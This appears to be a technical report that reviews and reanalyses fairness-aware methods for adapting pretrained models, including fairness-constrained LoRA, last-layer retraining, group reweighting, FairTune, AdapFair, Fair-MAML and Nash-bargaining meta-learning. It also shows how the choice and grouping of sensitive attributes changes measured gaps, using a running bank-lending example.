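A fairness penalty requires group labels for the training rows, but privacy rules may keep these from the model's developers. Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, divide the work between two parties. For example, a bank would hold applicants' features and repayment labels, and an auditor would hold separate data with features and group membership. Both parties start from the same frozen model and exchange only LoRA matrices.

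Three methods were tested on photographs of faces, with gender as the sensitive attribute. In sensitive unlearning, an auditor trains LoRA matrices to predict gender, and the developer subtracts a multiple of them from the model before training it for the task. Adversarial training alternates between training one set of matrices to make gender harder to predict and another to perform the task. An orthogonality loss penalizes overlap between the task matrices and the gender matrices, which should make the two rely on different directions in the network.

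In CelebA, the orthogonality loss reduced the true-positive-rate gap most for recognizing bald people, from 0.433 to 0.017, while accuracy rose slightly, from 0.983 to 0.986. But women whom annotators had labelled bald must be very rare. The reported selection rates imply that the original classifier labelled at most about ten women as bald in a test set of some 30,000 pictures (own calculation), so the improvement may depend on a handful of faces. The gap hardly changed for smiling or age, and fell from 0.028 to 0.012 for wearing a hat.

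Adversarial training also nearly closed the gap for baldness, but accuracy fell to 0.950 and precision fell from 0.575 to 0.304, so most of the people the classifier labelled bald were not. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on all four tasks, by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points. Sensitive unlearning had no clear benefit.

The explanation for the orthogonality loss is uncertain because of the published formula, which penalizes

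‖AᵀA(gender) − I‖²

and a matching term for the B matrices, where I is the identity matrix. Two sets of directions are orthogonal when their product is zero, not when it is the identity. Another term in the loss pushes the columns of A towards being perpendicular and of length 1, and for such matrices the printed penalty is smallest when the task and gender matrices are the same (own derivation). This may be a misprint. If the code matches it, however, orthogonality can't explain the results.

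### Retraining the last layer or a small adapter

The bank can also retrain only the network's last layer, which turns the final features into a score. One version, deep feature reweighting, uses held-out rows with equal numbers from every combination of group and label. It requires knowing each row's group, but not the groups of new applicants.

Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, investigates why last-layer retraining helps the worst-served group. One hypothesis was that it avoids features that have collapsed to a single point per class, and another was that it finds the boundary with the widest margin between classes. The experiments supported neither hypothesis, but worst-group accuracy rose with the share of minority groups in the held-out data. Fine-tuning the whole network with well-chosen class balancing did as well as last-layer retraining, which also suggests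 that data balance matters more than which layers stay frozen.

Chai and colleagues give each group its own constant in the last layer:

score = w · z + b(group)

A frozen layer reduces the network's features to two numbers, z, and training adjusts w and the two constants to maximize accuracy minus λ times the gap. Training only the constants is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each group. Retraining w can also change how the model ranks people. The table gives, in percent, accuracy and the equalized-odds gap, which is the sum of the true-positive-rate and false-positive-rate gaps.

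| Dataset | No adjustment | Balanced last layer | Group thresholds | Group constants and new w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.6 / 38.9 | 63.7 / 3.3 | 63.6 / 2.2 | 63.9 / 1.0 |
| Adult | 85.2 / 20.7 | 83.2 / 5.4 | 82.1 / 3.0 | 83.5 / 3.1 |
| CelebA, attractiveness | 82.7 / 26.4 | 81.2 / 4.8 | 80.8 / 5.5 | 81.5 / 3.0 |

All three adjustments are far better than random mixing, which would lower accuracy on Adult to about 77% at the smallest of these gaps (own calculation). Their accuracies differ by about one standard deviation or less. Hardt and colleagues proved that no method can beat thresholds on the best possible score, so retraining w should help only where the original score is imperfect. Group thresholds and group constants require knowing each new applicant's group, so the balanced last layer is the practical choice for a bank that can't use this information.

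Zhang and Ré take a similar approach with image–text models in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022). They train a small two-layer network, called an adapter, that modifies an image's embedding before the model compares it with the class names. Ordinary training moves each image's embedding towards that of its class name. They noticed that worst-group accuracy tended to be low when the embeddings of same-class images from different groups were far apart, and added a loss that pulls these embeddings together.

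Training uses the frozen model's own mistakes as a guide. It takes a picture u that the model misclassifies in zero-shot use, P pictures of the same class that the model gets right, and the most similar pictures from other classes. With s as the similarity between two adapted embeddings and τ as a scaling constant, the added loss is

−(1/P) Σₚ log [exp(s(u,p)/τ) / (exp(s(u,p)/τ) + Σₘ exp(s(u,m)/τ))]

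where p runs over the correctly classified pictures of the same class and m over those from other classes. The loss falls as u moves closer to the first set and away from the second. The method needs no group labels for training, only for the validation pictures used to choose settings.

Across nine benchmarks, worst-group accuracy rose by 8.5 to 56.0 points over zero-shot use. The table gives the worst-group and average accuracy, in percent, of a smaller version of CLIP on four of them.

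| Dataset | Zero-shot | New linear layer | Ordinary adapter | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.6 / 92.2 | 7.9 / 93.5 | 60.8 / 96.0 | 83.7 / 89.4 |
| CelebA | 74.0 / 81.9 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 36.1 / 94.2 | 90.0 / 90.7 |
| Living-17 | 6.0 / 86.7 | 53.3 / 90.8 | 70.7 / 94.0 | 62.0 / 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 39.1 / 69.9 | 51.3 / 77.7 | 68.8 / 86.0 | 60.7 / 80.9 |

On CelebA, training a new linear layer raised average accuracy by 13 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 62, so average accuracy is a poor guide to adaptation. The contrastive adapter fixed this problem, and so did retraining a linear layer after repeating the examples that the zero-shot classifier got wrong until they balanced the ones it got right. This simpler method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.6%.

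Ordinary adapters did better than contrastive ones on Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02, where ordinary training already helped the worst group. The groups are animal subclasses in Living-17 and source datasets in CIFAR-10.02, not groups of people. Zhang and Ré closed much of the gap by choosing the contrastive pictures at random instead of based on errors. Developers should therefore compare both kinds of adapter on validation data.

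### Weighting groups and rows

If 90 of the bank's 100 borrowers are older and 10 are younger, reweighting can give both groups the same total weight by multiplying each older borrower's row by 0.56 and each younger borrower's row by 5 (own calculation). Upsampling balances the groups by drawing younger borrowers' rows more often, while subsetting discards some older borrowers' rows. All three methods require group labels for the training rows, unless the developer balances classes instead and hopes that this also balances the groups.

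These methods are equivalent on average but behave differently over a long training run. In the experiments Zhang describes, worst-group test accuracy dropped sharply as training continued with upsampled or upweighted groups on CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments. Upweighting groups also led to this drop on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. Class balancing by upsampling or upweighting caused a similar collapse on CelebA and CivilComments, while subsetting was more stable.

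Zhang attributes the collapse to overfitting on a small group that training overemphasizes. In one class of CelebA, the smaller group has 1,387 pictures and the larger one 22,880, so balanced sampling shows each picture from the smaller group about 16 times as often (own calculation). A large network can memorize those pictures without learning to classify new ones from the same group.

Subsetting avoids the repetition but discards data, and on Waterbirds it removed examples from a small group within the larger class. Mixture balancing is a compromise that discards part of the larger class, then upsamples the smaller one less than would otherwise be needed. It beat the other methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but subsetting remained better on CelebA. Whichever method the bank uses, it should track worst-group accuracy on held-out rows during training and keep the best version instead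 of the last one.

FairIF gives every training row its own weight and needs group labels only for a small validation set. Wang and colleagues first train the model normally. They then use influence functions to estimate how a small change εᵢ in the weight of row i would affect the gap on the validation set:

new gap ≈ old gap + Σᵢ cᵢεᵢ

cᵢ depends on the gradient of row i, the gradient of the gap and the curvature of the loss. The method chooses weights that should bring the gaps in true-positive and true-negative rates to zero, then retrains the model with them. Wang and colleagues report better trade-offs than five earlier methods, with little or no loss of accuracy. But the estimate is only accurate for small changes in weight, and it assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the trained model, which is often untrue of large networks. With thousands of weights and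 only two gaps to close, many sets of weights also satisfy the equations, and some may work worse than others after retraining (own observation).

### Searching for the weights to update

When a model fits its training rows almost perfectly, a penalty on those rows has almost no gap to reduce, as Zietlow and colleagues argued. Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2023), in *FairTune*, respond by using validation data to decide which parts of the network to fine-tune. Their method has two levels:

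inner level: Δ(ω) = the changes to the weights, limited to the parts that ω selects, that minimize the ordinary training loss

outer level: choose ω to maximize the worst-served group's AUC on validation data, using the model with changes Δ(ω)

The mask ω has 36 yes-or-no entries, one each for the attention, feed-forward and normalization parts of each of the 12 layers. That makes about 69 billion combinations (own calculation), so a search algorithm proposes promising masks and learning rates and stops testing poor ones early. The fairness measure doesn't have to be smooth, because the outer level uses no gradients. The method needs group labels for scoring on the validation patients, but not for new patients.

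Dutt and colleagues tested fine-tuning with a fairness objective on seven sets of medical images, comparing age, gender, race or skin-type groups in 14 combinations of dataset and group type. Compared with full fine-tuning, it raised average AUC from 79.9% to 85.7% and average worst-group AUC from 76.7% to 83.1%, and it narrowed the average gap between groups from 4.6 to 3.6 points. Worst-group AUC rose in all 14 combinations, but the gap widened in four. Fine-tuning only the attention layers throughout the network raised average worst-group AUC to 77.9% but widened the gap to 5.7 points, so freezing most of the network doesn't narrow gaps by itself.

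Most of the gain in worst-group AUC came from the search rather than its fairness goal. On five of the datasets, searching for the best overall AUC raised worst-group AUC from 75.1% to 80.4%, and searching for the best worst-group AUC raised it to 82.2%. The fairness goal therefore accounts for 1.8 of the 7.1 points gained (own calculation). It also reduced the gap between groups to 3.4 points, compared with 5.0 when searching for the best overall AUC. The search took 48 hours of GPU time on one dataset, compared with 14 hours for tuning full fine-tuning, so part of its advantage over full fine-tuning may come from more extensive tuning.

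### Changing the inputs to a frozen model

When the bank can't change the model at all, it can adjust what goes in or what comes out. Group thresholds are the simplest change to the outputs. Huang, Tang and Chang (2024), in *AdapFair*, instead train a transformation T that alters applicants' features before the frozen model f receives them. They minimize

λ × prediction loss + (1 − λ) × W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' score distributions, and a larger λ puts more weight on accuracy. This distance measures how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's. In the earlier example, where one group scored 0.6 and 0.6 and the other 0.9 and 0.3, it is above zero even though the averages match. If it reaches zero, the selection-rate gap vanishes at every threshold.

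The transformation is a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible steps that preserves all the information in the features. Training it requires labels, group membership and the gradient of f with respect to its inputs. The method therefore wouldn't work with a commercial model that returns only predictions, even though Huang and colleagues call f a black box. One version uses a separate transformation for each group. Another uses the same transformation for everyone, so the bank doesn't need to know a new applicant's group.

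They applied the version with separate transformations to a DenseNet-201 model that classifies photographs of skin disease. For skin tone, the selection-rate gap fell from 0.171 to 0.047 and accuracy from 74.9% to 74.8%. For age, the gap fell from 0.310 to 0.035, but accuracy fell to 66.0%. Randomly replacing some of the model's predictions with a constant answer would match the age result if that answer were right for 65% of the pictures (own calculation), but the paper doesn't report how common each diagnosis is.

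AdapFair also did better than other methods when Huang and colleagues trained an income classifier on data from Michigan and applied it in Alabama. However, they did not update three of the competing methods after training them on Michigan data, while AdapFair appears to have learned its transformation from Alabama data. The result shows that a new transformation can adapt an old classifier to a new place, but not that AdapFair would do better than those three methods if they had the same data.

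### Which groups gained and which lost

The table shows the changes for the worse-served group and for everyone else separately, in percentage points. All figures are our own calculations from the papers' results. For contrastive adapters, the last column gives the minimum average loss for everyone else, because overall accuracy fell by that much even though the worst group gained.

| Comparison | Measure | Worse-served group | Better-served group or groups |
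|---|---|---|---|
| FairTune with full fine-tuning, 14 combinations | AUC | +6.4 | +5.4 |
| Orthogonality loss with ordinary LoRA, baldness | True-positive rate | about +49 | about +4 |
| Contrastive adapter with zero-shot use, Waterbirds | Accuracy | at least +47.1 | loss of more than 2.8 |
| Contrastive adapter with ordinary adapter, Waterbirds | Accuracy | at least +22.9 | loss of more than 6.6 |
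| Contrastive adapter with ordinary adapter, CelebA | Accuracy | at least +53.9 | loss of more than 3.5 |

FairTune has the strongest evidence of improvement without levelling down. The better-served group's AUC rose in 13 of the 14 combinations and fell by 0.2 points in the other. This makes sense for a method that helps the model generalize, since it can improve results for one group without losing correct predictions for another. The baldness result supports the same conclusion but is based on very few women.

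Contrastive adapters raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but lowered accuracy for other groups. On CelebA, they raised average accuracy by 8.8 points over zero-shot use, but were 3.5 points less accurate on average than an ordinary adapter. A developer who switched from an ordinary adapter would therefore lose average accuracy, which the zero-shot comparison alone doesn't show.

FairLoRA reports results by class rather than by group of people. With ViT on Waterbirds, the F1 score fell for both classes, by 1.6 points for the lower-scoring class and 0.6 for the higher-scoring one. With CLIP on GeoDE, it rose by 1.7 points for the lowest-scoring class and stayed about the same for the highest-scoring one (own calculations).

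Chai et al. and Huang et al. report only gaps and overall accuracy for these experiments. On Adult, accuracy fell by 1.7 points and the equalized-odds gap fell from 20.7 to 3.1 points, but the gap could have narrowed because women gained correct approvals, men lost them, or both.

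## Meta-learning for accuracy and fairness from few examples

A bank that opens a branch in a new town may have only ten past borrowers there, too few for the training methods above. Meta-learning is meant to help in such cases, but the term covers three procedures. Episodic fine-tuning, the version in TabTune, turns one dataset into many small practice tasks. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) learns a starting point for the model from many related tasks, such as the bank's existing branches, so that a few rows are enough to adapt the model to a new task. Other methods work on a single task and use a small validation set with group labels to learn how much weight to give each training row. Only MAML is designed for cases like the new branch, because the other two need a larger table from the task itself.

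### Episodes drawn from one dataset

Because episodes mimic the way people use an in-context model, episodic updates should disturb what it learned in pretraining less than updates that fit one table directly. The results partly support this. In their 2026 follow-up, Tanna and colleagues report that TabICL's average accuracy on the TALENT benchmark was 0.847 with its weights unchanged, 0.834 after episodic training and 0.767 after supervised fine-tuning. The learning rates and context sizes also differed, so the episodes may not explain the whole gap between the two training methods. Episodic training also doesn't always preserve accuracy. When it was done with LoRA, TabICL's accuracy on the same benchmark fell to 0.702.

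Episodic training doesn't by itself optimise for fairness, because the loss is still the prediction error on the query rows. This is consistent with the TabTune results, where the selection-rate gap fell for some models and rose for others.

Random sampling adds a problem for small groups. If a group makes up 3% of a large table, the chance that a support set of 48 rows includes none of its members is

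0.97⁴⁸ ≈ 0.23

In 38% of episodes, the 32 query rows include no members of the group, so those episodes give the model no direct feedback on its predictions for the group. Fewer than half of episodes have a member of the group in both the support and query sets. If 40% of the group repaid, only about a quarter of support sets contain both a member who repaid and one who defaulted (own calculations).

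*TabTune* (Tanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that discards episodes with missing label classes, but no such check for groups. The library's optional resampling also balances labels, not groups. A support set needs 99 rows to have a 95% chance of including someone from the 3% group (own calculation), so the 512 rows that TabTune uses for TabDPT are ample. The bank could instead reserve a few places in every episode for the small group, but this requires group labels for the training rows. If the table has only 30 people from that group, the same few borrowers would also appear repeatedly, and the model might memorize them, as it might with upsampling.

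### Fair-MAML

Slack, Friedler and Givental (2019), in *Fair Meta-Learning*, introduced Fair-MAML, which adds a fairness term R, with strength γ, to both loops of MAML. The inner loop, which adapts the shared weights to task i, becomes

θᵢ′ = θ − η∇[Lᵢ(θ) + γRᵢ(θ)]

and the outer loop, which moves the shared starting point, becomes

θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ [Lᵢ(θᵢ′) + γRᵢ(θᵢ′)]

The outer gradient passes through the inner step, which requires second derivatives, so the fairness term has to be cheap to compute. For equal selection rates it is

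R = 1 − average predicted probability of a positive answer in the protected group

For equal true-positive rates, the average covers only the members of the protected group whose true label is positive, whatever the model predicts for them. Slack and colleagues chose this form to raise the protected group's rate without lowering the other group's. But the term doesn't depend on the other group, so it still favors raising the protected group's rate after the gap has closed. If a large γ led the bank to lend to every younger applicant while older applicants kept their selection rate of 0.66, the gap would be 0.34 in the opposite direction, larger than the original 0.28 (own calculation).

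Slack and colleagues' first experiment uses points in a plane. In each of 100 training tasks, a random line through the origin separates positive points from negative ones. In the new task, the two classes are overlapping clouds, so no straight line separates them cleanly. The model adapts to this task in one gradient step, using five examples that are all positive and all from the protected group. A bank would face a similar problem if its only records from a new branch were five younger borrowers who had repaid. Slack and colleagues report the results mainly as plots of decision boundaries from individual draws. Fair-MAML separated the clouds reasonably well, while an ordinary pretrained network with the same fairness term usually failed.

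They conclude that Fair-MAML learned more useful internal features, but the new task is less novel than they suggest. A line through the origin with a slope of −0.5, well within the range used in training, classifies about 87% of the new points correctly (own calculation). The experiment therefore shows that a good starting point can make up for very one-sided data when the new task resembles the old ones.

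The second experiment uses real data on American communities, with each state as a task. The label is whether a community is in the top half of its state for violent crime, and the protected group consists of communities where African Americans are the largest or second-largest racial group. Slack and colleagues trained on 25 states and adapted to five others using ten communities from each. Fair-MAML had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the pretrained network, whether fairness was measured by selection rates or true-positive rates. At low values of γ it was also more accurate.

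The pretrained network made only one pass over the ten communities. Unlike an ordinary network, MAML is built to adapt in a single step, so more passes might have narrowed the difference with almost no extra computation. LAFTR, a method that learns features from which an adversary can't identify the group, failed with ten communities but roughly matched Fair-MAML with 50. Fair-MAML did better on selection rates and LAFTR on true-positive rates, so Fair-MAML's overall advantage is confined to very small samples.

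Fair-MAML's fairness can be fragile when the data shift. In a separate test on one held-out state, it reached 69% accuracy and a selection-rate ratio of 0.87. Slack and colleagues then made 2,000 copies of the test data with shifted feature averages, and the ratio stayed above 0.80 in only about half of them. They also caution that they tested Fair-MAML only with many related training tasks, which a bank with three branches would not have.

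### A covariance limit for few-shot image classification

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification*, replaced the fairness term with a limit on how closely the model's scores follow group membership:

|(1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)dᵢ| ≤ c

Here sᵢ is 1 or 0 according to the person's group, s̄ is the average of s, and dᵢ is meant to be the distance from the decision boundary. Unlike Fair-MAML's term, this term is smallest when the scores are unrelated to group. They added the limit to MAML and to two methods that classify a new picture by comparing it with the labelled ones. The table gives accuracy in percent and the covariance, before and after adding the limit, when the classifier chooses among five classes with one labelled picture of each. Omniglot contains handwritten characters, and mini-ImageNet contains photographs.

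| Method | Omniglot accuracy | Covariance | mini-ImageNet accuracy | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 98.1 → 89.4 | 0.39 → 0.18 | 44.2 → 35.5 | 0.91 → 0.61 |
| Matching networks | 98.0 → 96.5 | 0.45 → 0.14 | 44.8 → 37.1 | 0.10 → 0.06 |
| Prototypical networks | 98.5 → 86.4 | 0.44 → 0.10 | 43.3 → 39.9 | 0.09 → 0.05 |

On Omniglot, all three methods easily beat random mixing. On mini-ImageNet, mixing a fixed answer into MAML's predictions would have cut the covariance as much as the limit did and left accuracy at about 36% (own calculation), slightly above the limit's 35.5%.

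These results show little about fairness to people. The pictures have no real sensitive attribute, so Zhao and colleagues assigned one at random, with a different probability for each class. They also replaced the distance with the model's highest class probability, so the limit evens out the model's confidence across groups, not the classes it predicts. With such probabilities the covariance can't exceed 0.25 (own derivation), so the reported values must be on another scale. The unconstrained models received the sensitive attribute as an input and the constrained ones apparently didn't, which may account for part of the reduction.

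### Learning row weights through Nash bargaining

*Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that learn a weight for each training row. Like FairTune, these methods have two levels, but the outer level adjusts the rows' influence instead of choosing which parts of the network to train. For each batch, the method takes a trial training step, measures each group's loss on the validation set, and computes how each row's weight affects those losses. It then undoes the trial step and takes a real one with the new row weights. A row gets a high weight if learning from it improves the validation result, and a weight of zero if it makes the result worse.

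The methods differ in what they minimize on the validation set. LtR ("learning to reweight") minimizes the average of the groups' losses, Meta-gDRO the highest group loss, and FORML the difference between the highest and the lowest. *Component-Based Fairness in Face Attribute Classification with Bayesian Network-informed Meta Learning* (2025) is a variation that uses the true-positive-rate gap on validation pictures.

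A change of weights that helps one group can hurt another. Suppose there are two training rows, and the older group's loss falls fastest when their weights change in the direction (3, 0), while the younger group's falls fastest in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). The average of the two directions is (1.2, 0.4). Multiplying it by the younger group's direction gives

1.2 × (−0.6) + 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.40

The result is negative, so the younger group's loss rises (own example). The older group's gradient is longer and outweighs the younger group's. FORML has the worst conflicts because raising the best-served group's loss also narrows the difference it minimizes, so its objective rewards levelling down. On a Portuguese bank's marketing data, none of FORML's updates helped both age groups, compared with 60% of LtR's.

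Zeng and colleagues treat the groups as parties to a negotiation. If gᵢ is the direction that lowers group i's loss fastest, gᵢ · d is the group's progress from a small step in direction d. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the direction of limited length that maximizes the product

(g₁ · d) × (g₂ · d) × … × (g_K · d)

with every factor above zero. A group with almost no progress drags the whole product towards zero, so the solution can't ignore anyone. It has the form

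d = Σᵢ αᵢgᵢ, where αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ · d)

so groups that progress less get more weight. With two groups, this amounts to scaling both gradients to length 1 and adding them (own derivation). In the example, the sum is (0.4, 0.8), and the groups' progress is 1.2 and 0.4. If no direction helps everyone, the method falls back on the original objective for that step.

Bargaining finds improvements for every group but doesn't favor equal outcomes. Once the model reaches the Pareto frontier, no such improvements remain, and one group's loss may still be much higher than the other's. A second stage therefore returns to the chosen fairness objective to move the model along the frontier towards a more equal outcome. In the experiments on real data, bargaining took up the first 15 of 50 epochs. Zeng and colleagues prove that small enough bargaining steps don't raise any group's validation loss. The proof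 covers the row weights before the method sets negative ones to zero, and they don't have a theory to explain why the second stage stayed near the frontier in their simulations.

In the reported results, adding bargaining to FORML improves AUC by up to 10% and reduces disparity, the largest AUC gap between groups, by up to 67%. These two figures come from different datasets. Each cell gives overall AUC, the AUC gap and the worst group's AUC, averaged over five runs.

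| Dataset and groups | Ordinary training | FORML | FORML with bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 0.697 / 0.013 / 0.691 | 0.706 / 0.039 / 0.686 | 0.779 / 0.029 / 0.764 |
| Titanic survival, sex | 0.972 / 0.056 / 0.944 | 0.950 / 0.033 / 0.933 | 0.972 / 0.011 / 0.967 |
| Adult, race | 0.668 / 0.225 / 0.544 | 0.710 / 0.290 / 0.540 | 0.775 / 0.134 / 0.688 |
| Credit default, sex | 0.634 / 0.024 / 0.622 | 0.554 / 0.017 / 0.545 | 0.611 / 0.033 / 0.595 |

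The 10% gain is on the marketing data, where adding bargaining to FORML raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.779. Without bargaining, FORML was so unstable that its 95% confidence interval, 0.605 to 0.807, includes the improved result. The improvement over ordinary training is more convincing, because ordinary training had an AUC of 0.697 with a very narrow interval. But the gap between age groups was more than twice as large as under ordinary training, even though the worse-served group gained.

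The 67% reduction is the fall in the average gap from 0.033 to 0.011 on the Titanic data, where the test set has 36 people, 18 of each sex. The figures fit an AUC computed from yes-or-no predictions, where one mistake changes a group's score by 1/18, or 0.056. An average gap of 0.033 would then mean that one sex had one more mistake than the other in three of the five runs, and 0.011 would mean that this happened in one run (own calculations). The whole reduction may come from the prediction for one passenger in each of two runs.

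Bargaining was tested with three objectives on seven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. It narrowed the gap in 12 of the 21 cases, widened it in five and left it unchanged in four. Overall AUC rose in 15 cases and fell in three. Compared with ordinary training, FORML with bargaining had a smaller gap in only three of the seven combinations but a higher worst-group AUC in five (own counts). The method is therefore better at helping the worst-served group than at equalizing results, though it doesn't always help that group most. On Adult with race, LtR without bargaining did better than FORML with bargaining on all three measures, with an overall AUC of 0.803, a gap of 0.090 and a worst-group AUC of 0.755.

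The validation sets that determine the row weights are tiny. The Titanic set has four people, one for each combination of sex and outcome, and the marketing set has 12. Zeng and colleagues attribute the weak results on credit default and on the American communities data to validation sets whose features carry little information about the labels. In the communities data, one group also had no negative examples left for training. A bank could easily collect a larger validation set, and the benefits of bargaining might then differ from those in these experiments.

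### A 2025 comparison on stress detection

*Fairness-Aware Few-Shot Learning for Audio-Visual Stress Detection* (Shelke, Sneh and colleagues, 2025) tests these methods on recordings of people giving stressful speeches, with gender as the sensitive attribute. All the methods use the same type of network. The paper also tests FEAST, which adapts using extra examples, and the researchers' own method, FairM2S. The table gives accuracy and the true-positive-rate gap with five labelled examples per class. The first row is this report's calculation, which assumes the test sets had the same mix of labels as the full datasets.

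| Method | SAVSD, 128 people | StressID, 53 people | AVD, 101 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "stressed" | 0.52 / 0 | 0.70 / 0 | 0.54 / 0 |
| MAML | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.66 / 0.16 | 0.60 / 0.18 |
| Fair-MAML | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.69 / 0.18 | 0.56 / 0.26 |
| MAML with covariance limit | 0.53 / 0.31 | 0.69 / 0.23 | 0.59 / 0.26 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.52 / 0.07 | 0.58 / 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.06 |
| FEAST | 0.56 / 0.15 | 0.58 / 0.08 | 0.61 / 0.24 |
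| FairM2S | 0.60 / 0.01 | 0.75 / 0.06 | 0.68 / 0.10 |

Fair-MAML had a larger true-positive-rate gap than plain MAML on all three datasets, whether it learned from one, three or five examples per class. Most of the differences are smaller than the standard deviations, but there is no sign that the fairness term helped. Nash bargaining had small gaps, but it was no more accurate than always giving the same answer. On StressID, always answering "stressed" would have beaten every method except FairM2S.

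FairM2S penalizes the equalized-odds gap in both the inner and outer loops. It also removes the part of each outer update that lies along the difference between the two groups' gradients. For small steps, the remaining update changes both groups' losses by the same amount, so it preserves any existing difference in loss (own derivation).

Shelke and colleagues highlight FairM2S's accuracy of 78.1% and gap of 0.06 on StressID with one example per class. The average and standard deviation of that accuracy match two runs with 12 and 13 correct answers out of 16. Always answering "stressed" would get about 11 right. The paper describes five runs of each configuration, but in five of the nine settings the standard deviation of FairM2S's gap is 1.41 times its average, as it would be if there were only two runs and one had no gap (own calculations). The gap also varied erratically on SAVSD, where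 it was 0.06 with one example per class, 0.43 with three and 0.01 with five.

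## How the choice of sensitive attribute changes the result

Every gap in this report is between groups that researchers chose. A model can perform almost equally well for men and women but very differently for younger and older people. The size of a gap also depends on where researchers draw the line between groups, how each person's group was recorded, and how they combine the results for several groups into one number.

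### Which attribute

*In-Hospital Stroke Risk-State Classification from PPG-Derived Hemodynamic Features* (2026) gives F1 scores for one frozen model, which classifies hospital patients' stroke risk from a pulse sensor. The scores were 0.958 for women and 0.950 for men, a difference of 0.008. By race, White patients had the highest score (0.956) and Asian patients the lowest (0.921), a difference of 0.035, with Black patients in between (0.944). By age, the scores were 0.981 and 0.938, a difference of 0.043. The age gap is about five times the gap between the sexes, although both come from the same predictions. F1 also depends on base rates, so these differences don't translate directly into unequal error rates. The gaps varied even more by attribute for the glaucoma models in the FairCLIP study, where they were far larger for language than for gender.

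Averaging over datasets involves choosing a sensitive attribute for each one. An appendix to the TabTune paper lists the sensitive attributes available in its nine datasets.

| Dataset | Sensitive attributes listed |
|---|---|
| Adult | Race, sex, age |
| German credit | Age, personal status and sex |
| COMPAS | Race, sex |
| Credit card defaults, Taiwan | Sex, education, marital status |
| School results, Portugal | Gender, race or ethnicity, parents' education |
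| Law school admissions | Race, sex |
| Employees leaving IBM | Gender, age, marital status, relationship satisfaction |
| Mortgage applications, New York | Race, ethnicity, sex, age |
| American health survey | Gender, age, race, ethnicity |

There are 13,824 ways to pick one sensitive attribute per dataset (own calculation), each with its own average gap. Tanna and colleagues don't specify which choice they used for their results, but they acknowledge that specifying the attributes by hand may bias the evaluation. Comparisons between adaptation methods are still meaningful if every run used the same attributes, but the size of the gaps is hard to interpret. The fall in OrionBiX's gaps after meta-learning might also not appear with other attributes.

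The listed attributes also differ in kind. Relationship satisfaction is a rating, and dissatisfied employees probably leave more often. If they do, base rates differ between the groups, and a gap in selection rates is not a sign of discrimination. Listing race for the Portuguese school data is probably a mistake, since the public data has no race column, though a different dataset with a similar name does.

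### Where to cut an attribute

Age is a number, so researchers have to divide it into groups before they can compute a gap. Zhang and Chunara (2024) split people at 35 in *Leveraging vision-language models for fair facial attribute classification*. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) uses four bands, from 18–29 to 65–89.

The bank has been comparing borrowers aged 25 or under with everyone older. Its model approved 54 of the 60 older borrowers who repaid. Suppose it approved 24 of the 25 aged 26 to 40, 24 of the 25 aged 41 to 60, and 6 of the 10 over 60. The table shows the true-positive-rate gap for different ways of grouping the borrowers (own example).

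| Cut | Repayers approved in each group | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| At 25 | 32 of 40, 54 of 60 | 0.10 |
| At 40 | 56 of 65, 30 of 35 | 0.00 |
| At 60 | 80 of 90, 6 of 10 | 0.29 |
| All four bands | 32 of 40, 24 of 25, 24 of 25, 6 of 10 | 0.36 |

With a cut at 40, each group contains one band that the model serves well and one that it serves badly, so the gap disappears. The two largest gaps depend on ten people. If the model had approved two more of them, the gap for four bands would be 0.16.

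*Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025), which deals mainly with skin tone, proposes to look for the cut that reveals the most discrimination. It chooses the groups that maximize

Σₖ (share of people in group k) × (positive rate in group k − overall positive rate)²

Weighting by group size keeps a few people from dominating the choice. If the bank used true-positive rates instead of positive rates, its best single cut would be at 60 (own calculation). A search for the largest gap picks up chance differences, so the bank should choose the cut on one set of borrowers and measure the gap on another. The bank also has to fix the number of groups beforehand, because splitting a group can never lower the weighted sum (own observation).

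### Coarse categories of race

Racial categories also reflect a choice about how to divide people into groups, though the data come with that choice already made. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, studied 418,000 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Patients describe their own race, either broadly ("Asian") or more precisely ("Asian - Chinese"). This gave four coarse groups and 26 granular ones, counting patients who gave only a broad answer as a granular group of their own.

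The study trained logistic regressions to predict three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return within 72 hours. It used four performance measures, including false-positive and false-negative rates. In 34 of the 48 combinations of outcome, measure and coarse group, at least one granular group differed significantly from its coarse group (own count). Movva and colleagues also compared the standard deviation across the four coarse groups with the average standard deviation within them. The variation within groups was larger for 9 of the 12 pairs of outcome and measure, sometimes more than twice as large. A model that performs equally well for Asian and White patients overall could therefore still perform worse for Korean or Brazilian patients.

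Base rates explain part of this. Brazilian patients, whom the coarse data count as White, needed admission less often than White patients as a whole, and the model gave them more false negatives and fewer false positives. Across the 26 groups, three of the four measures correlated with how often the outcome occurred, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.88. The fourth, AUC, doesn't depend mechanically on base rates, but it still varied significantly in 6 of 12 cases (own count). Group size mattered little for two of the three outcomes, much as Kenfack and colleagues and Ding and colleagues found for pretrained models.

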